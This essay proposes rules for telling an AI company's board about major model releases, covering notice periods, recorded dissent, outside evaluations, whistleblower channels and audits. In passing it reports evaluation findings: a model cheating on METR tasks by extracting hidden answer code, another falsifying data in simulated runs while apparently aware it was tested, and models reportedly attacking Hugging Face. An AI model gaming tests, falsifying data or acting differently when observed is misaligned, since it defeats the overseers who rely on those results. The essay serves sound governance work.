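Most of the notice's content already exists in some form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety reports that the EU's Code requires include risk analysis, safeguards, model behavior and outside evaluations. For a company that follows the Code, a complete notice is largely a two-page covering letter for documents its staff have already written.

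Dissent is the part of the notice that managers are most likely to leave out. Several people who thought OpenAI had rushed the GPT-4o tests described their worries anonymously to a newspaper. A company's lawyers may object that a written record of disagreement will be shown to a jury if the model causes harm. That concern is reasonable, but the judge in the second Boeing case refused to treat thorough reporting to directors as evidence of bad faith. If the lawyers' advice keeps a serious objection from the board, the directors will decide without knowing about it. The notice should quote the objectors and list whom management asked, so that a report of "no dissent" can't mean that nobody asked.

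Management should set its stopping conditions before the results come in. The GPT-4o fallback was sensible, but the reported version left "anything alarming" undefined, and a team a few days from launch will be reluctant to call a result alarming. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer, because it has the company write down, before deploying a model, why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. A board could ask for the same document plus a commitment to suspend the model if those conditions arise.

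Written limits also help directors judge a decision to stop a launch. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) lists problems with task authorization among the test findings. If a first notice about GPT-6.1 Astra had set a limit for such problems, directors could have compared the results with that limit themselves.

### Why the documents have to be attached

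A summary can be false, as Altman's account of the three GPT-4 features reportedly was. If the rule requires management to attach each approval, a director can see that one is missing without asking for the documents, as Toner had to.

Summaries can also mislead without containing an error. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A manager could correctly attribute "11 hours" to METR in a summary and still leave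 directors more confident in the figure than METR was.

Apollo's work on Astra carries a similar risk. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra often seemed aware that it was being tested. Given this and the little time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI included this caveat in its system card, but it would be among the first things cut from a one-page note to directors.

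Outside testers should send their reports to the secretary as well as to management. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. A company's good reasons for keeping secrets from the public don't apply to its own directors, who should see the report before anyone edits it.

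### What directors can do with it

A notice can have several effects, and a rule can combine them.

| Effect | Who can use it | If nobody acts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Any director, by asking questions | The launch goes ahead | Management may launch an hour after sending the notice |
| Right to call a meeting | A set number of directors | The launch goes ahead | Management may launch before the meeting |
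| Waiting period | It applies automatically | The launch goes ahead when the period ends | It also slows harmless releases |
| Delay on request | One or more directors | The launch goes ahead on the planned date | A director may use it to bargain |
| Vote | A majority | The launch does not happen | Directors may put off a difficult decision |

Giving directors information can have an effect by itself, as the informal delays described in Kolter's testimony suggest, but only if managers are willing to wait while directors ask questions. A right to call a meeting also depends on managers' willingness to wait, so it works best with a waiting period long enough to hold one. Under Delaware law, a company's bylaws determine who may call a special meeting, and a board should check that its directors can do so without going through the chief executive.

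The number of directors needed to delay a release strongly affects how often delays occur. Suppose each of nine directors independently has a 3% chance of objecting to any release. There is a 24% chance that at least one objects and just under a 3% chance that two or more do. If a company has 15 major releases a year and each delay lasts seven days, a one-director rule would delay releases by a total of about 25 days a year, and a two-director rule by about 3. In practice, objections would cluster around the worrying releases, as a board would want. Two is a reasonable number because a director can usually persuade one colleague of a serious concern but often can't win support for a grudge.

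The two directors should explain in writing what would satisfy them, such as a missing test result. They should use the power only once for each release. After seven days, they need a majority of the board to stop the release.

### Silence, emergencies and late changes

When a release goes ahead because no director responded to a notification, management should not describe this as approval, either at the time or after an accident. If the release requires a vote, silence counts as a refusal. The federal access arrangement shows the trouble a rule can cause when it doesn't specify the effect of silence. The order sets no deadline for the government to respond (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so a developer that offers a model for review may not know how long to wait.

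A director who doesn't respond may not have seen the notice. Directors should confirm receipt within three days, and the secretary should telephone those who don't. The notice period should still run from delivery, because a director could otherwise delay a launch by not opening an email.

Some changes can't wait 14 days, such as fixing a flaw in a model's software that attackers are already exploiting. The rule should let management repair a security flaw, tighten a safeguard, restrict access or withdraw a model immediately, provided it tells the directors within 24 hours. This exception should cover only changes that reduce risk. Management couldn't use it to respond to a competitor's launch, and if a repair is released with new features, the features would still need a notice. A new model that would help defenders during an attack is a harder case. The committee can use its power to shorten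 the wait for such a model, which keeps at least a few directors involved.

When a product changes after the directors have read the notice, management should send a correction if the change would have altered the notice in a way that a reasonable director would care about, and then wait at least five days. A change that is itself a major release under the rule, such as loosening a filter past the limit for safeguards, needs a complete new notice. Suitable triggers for updating the notice are the events that OpenAI's framework says could require the company to update a model's safety report: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

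The company should keep sending the board corrections after the launch. On September 22, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its scores on a test of answers to health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. The mistake was probably minor, but directors who had relied on the original scores should not have to find the change in a public log.

The following clause combines these choices:

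> The secretary shall send every director a complete notice, with all supporting documents, at least 14 days before a major release. Before the first release of a base model, or any release that requires consultation or approval, the secretary shall also send a first notice at least 30 days ahead. The safety committee may shorten the 14 days to no fewer than three. Any two directors may call a meeting on 48 hours' notice, and may together delay a release once, for up to seven days. A director's silence is not approval. If the facts in a notice change, management shall send a correction and wait five days. Management may reduce a risk at once and notify the directors within 24 hours.

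### What banks do before selling a new product

Banks have worked with a similar procedure for more than twenty years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance in 2004 and replaced it with *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017). Under the newer guidance, management should inform the board of "all material new activities", including what it found when it investigated the risks and how it plans to manage them. The board or a committee then considers whether the activity fits the bank's strategy and risk appetite.

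The guidance also applies to existing products that a bank changes substantially or offers to new customers or through new channels. ChatGPT would fit that description well. Under the guidance, managers consult legal, compliance, security and audit staff before they start, and choose the measurements that would signal a need to withdraw. When another company supplies the product, managers should not rely too heavily on that company's assurances. The OCC does not set a number of days for these steps or expressly require the board to vote on each product.

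European supervisors put more weight on the procedure than on individual products. Guidelines reproduced by Better Regulation direct them to check that a bank has a well-documented policy, approved by its management body, for approving new products and significant changes, and that risk and compliance staff take part in those approvals. Separate European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines for mortgages, deposits and other retail products require banks to identify the customers a product is meant for and to test it. The EBA published a revised version of these guidelines on June 30, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA revises guidelines on product oversight and governance for retail banking products* (2026).

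Evidence that these procedures work is thin. The OCC's bulletin contains no data, and no study seems to compare banks with strong approval procedures to banks with weak ones. The OCC (2004) guidance treated a significant change in lending standards as a modified product that needed review, yet American lenders loosened their mortgage standards while it was in force, before the financial crisis of 2008. Many of the worst loans came from lenders the OCC did not supervise, so the guidance may have restrained the banks it covered, but nobody appears to have measured whether it did.

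An AI company that adopted the banks' procedure would also lack the outside supervision that accompanies it. OCC examiners review banks' new activities as part of their regular supervision, and the agency expects managers to discuss a major departure from the bank's business plans with it before they begin. No American agency examines AI developers in this way, so the board would have to find out for itself whether managers were following the procedure.

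## How notification rules fail, and how to check that one works

A board can find most signs that its notification rule is failing in records the company already keeps.

### Launches under another name

Managers who want to avoid sending a notice can call a launch a preview, an update or an experiment. A rule can cover previews and add up small changes, but managers can still aim just below any numerical limit, so a cluster of releases there is a warning sign. Suppose a rule requires notice when the share of dangerous requests a model refuses falls by more than five percentage points. Over two years, nine updates each lower that share by an amount within one point of the five-point limit, and all nine stay below it. If each fall were equally likely to land on either side of the limit, the chance of all nine landing below it would be one in 512.

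The engineers may have worked hard to stay within the limit, as the board would want. Or they may have rerun the test until it gave a smaller fall, so someone outside the product team should check how they measured the fall.

Relabelling a release to avoid notifying the board is harder if safety reviewers rather than product managers classify releases. The company secretary can also compare the notices each quarter with the deployment records, which identify the models that served each customer regardless of their marketing names.

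### Notices that directors don't read

Board papers are already long. Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing them, puts the average set at 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. In its research, 63% of respondents were not confident that directors read the papers in full before meetings. The company profits from such findings, but the sample was large. Gearing-Bell, a company secretary who heard the results at a conference, reports that it covered 1,857 people at 1,676 organizations.

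A notification rule could lengthen board papers that are already growing. ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, studied the growth and found that 92% of the papers contained more compliance reporting and 88% contained more risk reporting. A release notice involves some of each. The Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries, warns that a board pack that reports everything "leaves directors to do the distilling".

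To check whether directors read a notice, the secretary can telephone each of them a week later and ask what the main unresolved risk was. This is a better check than the record of opened files that board software can usually provide, because people open many files they don't read. If only three of nine directors can answer, the notices aren't working. The secretary should then send notices separately from the meeting papers, with the main risk in the first two lines. The board can also drop any trigger that has produced ten notices in a year without a single question.

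### Notices sent too late to matter

A notice can meet its deadline and still come too late if management has already promised customers a date and reserved the computing capacity. Signs of this are that nearly all notices go out on the last permitted day, and that launch dates appear in customer contracts before the directors hear of them.

Engineers can prevent the worst cases by setting the deployment software to block a major release until the secretary enters the date of the notice. Emergency fixes would need an override, which the software should log.

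Financial pressure is harder to deal with. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. This would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and executives' pay. The 90-day figure is a stress test rather than a forecast. If the company could not afford even a two-week delay, directors would have little choice when a notice arrived, and they should know that before the company sets a launch date.

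### Directors who always agree

Boards rarely oppose their chief executives. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the board minutes of Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Directors disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, and on 99% of issues they saw only one option. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues. The sample was only eleven companies according to the paper, or nine according to a 2012 summary of the same title by NBER, an American economic research organization. The minutes date from 2007 to 2009, and directors at an AI developer may behave differently.

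Still, the figures help in deciding what to measure. Suppose a company sends its board 15 notices a year. If directors disagreed with 3.3% of them, there would be a 60% chance of a year without disagreement, so such a year reveals very little. If they asked for more information on 8% of notices, the chance of a year without a request would be 29%, and the chance of two such years in a row would be 8%. A lack of questions is therefore a better warning sign than a lack of disagreement, especially since a dangerous model should prompt more questions than an average agenda item.

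One remedy is to require every notice to describe a real alternative, such as launching to 40 customers instead of all of them or launching a month later, and to state its cost. The chair can also ask a different director each time to argue against the release. That may become a formality. A director who doesn't understand the tests also can't argue about them for long, so the safety committee should have money to hire its own expert.

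### Warnings that stop below the board

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response.

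A Chinese account of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development work and recognized that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. According to employees cited in the same account, OpenAI's president and its head of information security make many of the daily security decisions, and Sam Altman is not deeply involved. If so, a notice based on what the chief executive knew could leave out such a warning without anyone meaning to hide it.

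The accounts do not establish whether the directors heard about the emails, but earlier warnings apparently did reach them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to five people familiar with the matter, staff began raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working. If the five people are right, the board had the information and staff still saw too little change, a problem that a better notice would not have fixed.

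Information can also get lost when several teams each hold part of it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and divided its work by subject, so that no single team had all the information. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If that is right, the board's view of the combined risk may depend heavily on one executive.

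Filtering is hard to see while it is happening, but after an incident the secretary can find the first written warning and count the days until a director saw it. Two days is normal, but a gap of two months means that somebody decided the board did not need to know, or that nobody thought to ask. Notices that never record dissent are another sign of filtering.

### The letter of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak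 had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang says the reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had once given her and failed to remove. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations in an internal memo and wrote, "We do not terminate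 employees for raising concerns."

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but the remaining staff may still have become more cautious, since they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. It is also unclear whether the SSC examined the case before the letter arrived. Mikita Balesni had been discussing some of his work with board members, but an employee who learns of a danger should not need personal contacts on the board, or a resignation, to report it. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes another departing employee, who criticized the company's fast pace in a public essay, but directors who depend on such essays are again getting their information from the news.

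### What a second channel adds

A second reporting channel lets staff reach directors without going through the managers who heard the first warning. California law requires large developers to accept anonymous reports and share them with directors quarterly. A board can go further by naming a committee member or an outside lawyer to receive reports directly and forward urgent ones within a day. It can also require management to tell the committee before dismissing anyone who works on safety testing, or within a day if the person has to leave at once. The committee could then ask to see the evidence, though it would not need a veto.

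Suppose managers pass on 70% of serious warnings, and staff independently report half of all serious warnings through the second channel. The share that never reaches the board then falls from 30% to 15%. If staff fear losing their jobs and report only 10%, the share falls only to 27%.

The channel also lets directors check what managers tell them. Suppose managers pass on ten warnings in a year and staff report six, including four that managers also passed on. If managers passed on the same share of all warnings, two-thirds, there were about 15, of which the directors saw 12. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is probably too low because the most alarming problems tend to be reported by both groups.

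Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and others will be about pay. Someone with technical knowledge has to sort them so that the directors don't start to ignore this channel too.

### Speed, leaks and liability

Executives will object to a notice period because it will delay some launches, and a competitor will occasionally gain from the delay. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, according to Jackson. But a two-week notice that runs while staff finish their tests does far less harm than a cancellation, and a safety committee can shorten the wait for an urgent launch. The company should record how many days each launch waited only because of the rule. If the total is 40 days in a year when directors asked no questions, the board isn't using the notice period and should shorten it.

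Leaks are a more serious worry, because a complete notice summarizes a model's weaknesses. The secretary can keep the most dangerous details, such as working attack methods, in a reading room rather than send them out. But many employees already know far more than the notice contains, so telling nine directors about a launch increases the risk only slightly. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, although OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, AsiaOne reports.

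Once a company's shares trade publicly, directors who know about an unannounced release may have inside information, and they can't lawfully trade on it. If the board gets 15 notices a year, each 14 days before a release, directors could be unable to trade for up to 210 days. American rules let them trade under plans they adopt in advance, as long as they have no inside information when they adopt the plan and wait at least 90 days before trading under it. These limits are a nuisance for directors who want to sell shares, but they hardly justify keeping directors ignorant of the company's main products.

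Directors themselves may prefer not to know. In a KPMG survey (2025), 40% of respondents said that greater accountability and personal liability for directors had harmed governance and oversight, while 30% said it had helped and 30% saw no effect. In Delaware, however, ignorance offers limited protection under the *Caremark* duty, and the second Boeing case showed that receiving many reports does not by itself prove bad faith. The main danger for directors is knowingly ignoring a clear warning. They can protect themselves by asking a question and having the secretary record the answer, so what a cautious lawyer would advise is mostly also good oversight.

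### Should regulators decide instead?

Jackson argues that no private company should decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release. The best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and even if OpenAI behaves well, companies that have fallen behind have a strong incentive to take risks.

A board notification rule gives directors no power over a competitor's launch, and it won't stop a board that is as eager to launch as its managers. A company might also cite its notification rule as a reason not to regulate it, and legislators should not accept that argument.

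Even a government that wanted to approve releases would need accurate information from inside the company. Jackson mentions that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. A company that can't get bad news to its own directors within a day will probably be slow to tell a regulator too. Banks have both outside examiners and internal approval procedures. A board can also adopt a notification rule at its next meeting, whereas a law takes years.

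### Where to write the rule

The same sentence has different force depending on the document that contains it. The table assumes a Delaware company.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Management policy | The chief executive, unless the board has reserved that power | The chief executive; the board, through its power over managers |
| Board resolution | A majority vote of the board | The board |
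| Bylaws | Stockholders, and directors too if the charter allows it | Directors or stockholders, in court if necessary |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders together | Directors or stockholders, in court if necessary |
| Agreement with an attorney general | Normally both parties together | The attorney general |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually an attorney general or a regulator |

A management policy is quick to write and improve, but it offers little protection because the managers it is supposed to bind can change it. Most companies should probably start with a board resolution, which managers cannot change on their own. However, a new board majority, perhaps one chosen by a chief executive who has won a fight with the old board, can quickly repeal the resolution. A charter provision is much harder to remove, and also much harder to correct if its definition of a major release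 turns out to be wrong.

The company can therefore split the rule across three documents. The bylaws would require notice to every director before a major release, a board resolution would set the definitions and numbers, and a management policy would assign the work to particular staff. OpenAI's agreement with California shows that an attorney general can obtain a precise notice rule when a company needs something from the state, but most developers will never be in that position.

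A right to enforce a rule may also be narrower than it looks. Sharma notes that under the agreement governing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the terms only if they have held at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. The trustees and the company have separate rights. Shareholders also can't complain about a late notice if they never learn of it. The board could publish the number of late and missing notices each year without revealing anything about the models. It could also reduce the bonus of an executive who launches without notice.

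### A yearly audit

The auditor should report to the safety committee instead of the chief executive and start from the deployment records. Suppose a company made 300 product changes in a year. The auditor reviews them all and finds 12 launches that required notice. The board received notices for 10 of these, and 7 arrived on time. Coverage is 10 out of 12, or 83%, and timely coverage is 7 out of 12, or 58%. If the auditor had started from the secretary's file of notices, coverage would have appeared to be 100% and timely coverage 70%, because the file would not have included the two launches without notices.

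If 300 records are too many to read, an auditor can check a sample. Suppose management lists 12 launches that needed notice, and the auditor picks 48 of the other 288 changes at random and finds one that needed a notice nobody sent. At that rate, about six of the 288 changes needed notice, so perhaps 18 launches required it in total and coverage was only 56%. The number of missed launches could plausibly be anywhere from one to about thirty, but finding even one in the sample is a good reason to read the rest.

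Every launch counts equally in these percentages. One of the two missing notices might concern a minor voice feature and the other a model that can attack power grids, so the auditor should describe each failure and find out who decided that no notice was needed.

Coverage also doesn't show whether the notices made any difference. Further counts from the same hypothetical year come closer.

| Measure | Launches | Share of 12 |
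|---|---|---|
| The board received a notice | 10 | 83% |
| The notice was on time | 7 | 58% |
| It was on time and had every document attached | 5 | 42% |
| A director asked a question and got an answer before launch | 4 | 33% |
| Management changed its plan because of a director's question | 2 | 17% |

To fill in the last row, the auditor compares the plan in the notice with what the company launched, then checks the minutes and emails for the reason behind each change, because many changes will have come from test results and would have happened anyway. The count can also miss changes, since managers who know that directors will read about a weak safeguard may fix it before they write the notice. The auditor can check for this by reading early drafts and asking the safety staff. The board should not set a target for this row, because two changes in a year may be plenty if one of them kept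 a dangerous feature off the market.

The auditor can also take each serious problem that appeared after a launch and check whether the notice had mentioned it. If the notices mentioned only one in five of these problems, the tests or the people summarizing them are missing too much.

Finally, the auditor should ask each director which launches and incidents they first heard about from the news, a partner or a chance conversation. In 2022, OpenAI's outside directors could have named ChatGPT and the GPT-4 test in India.
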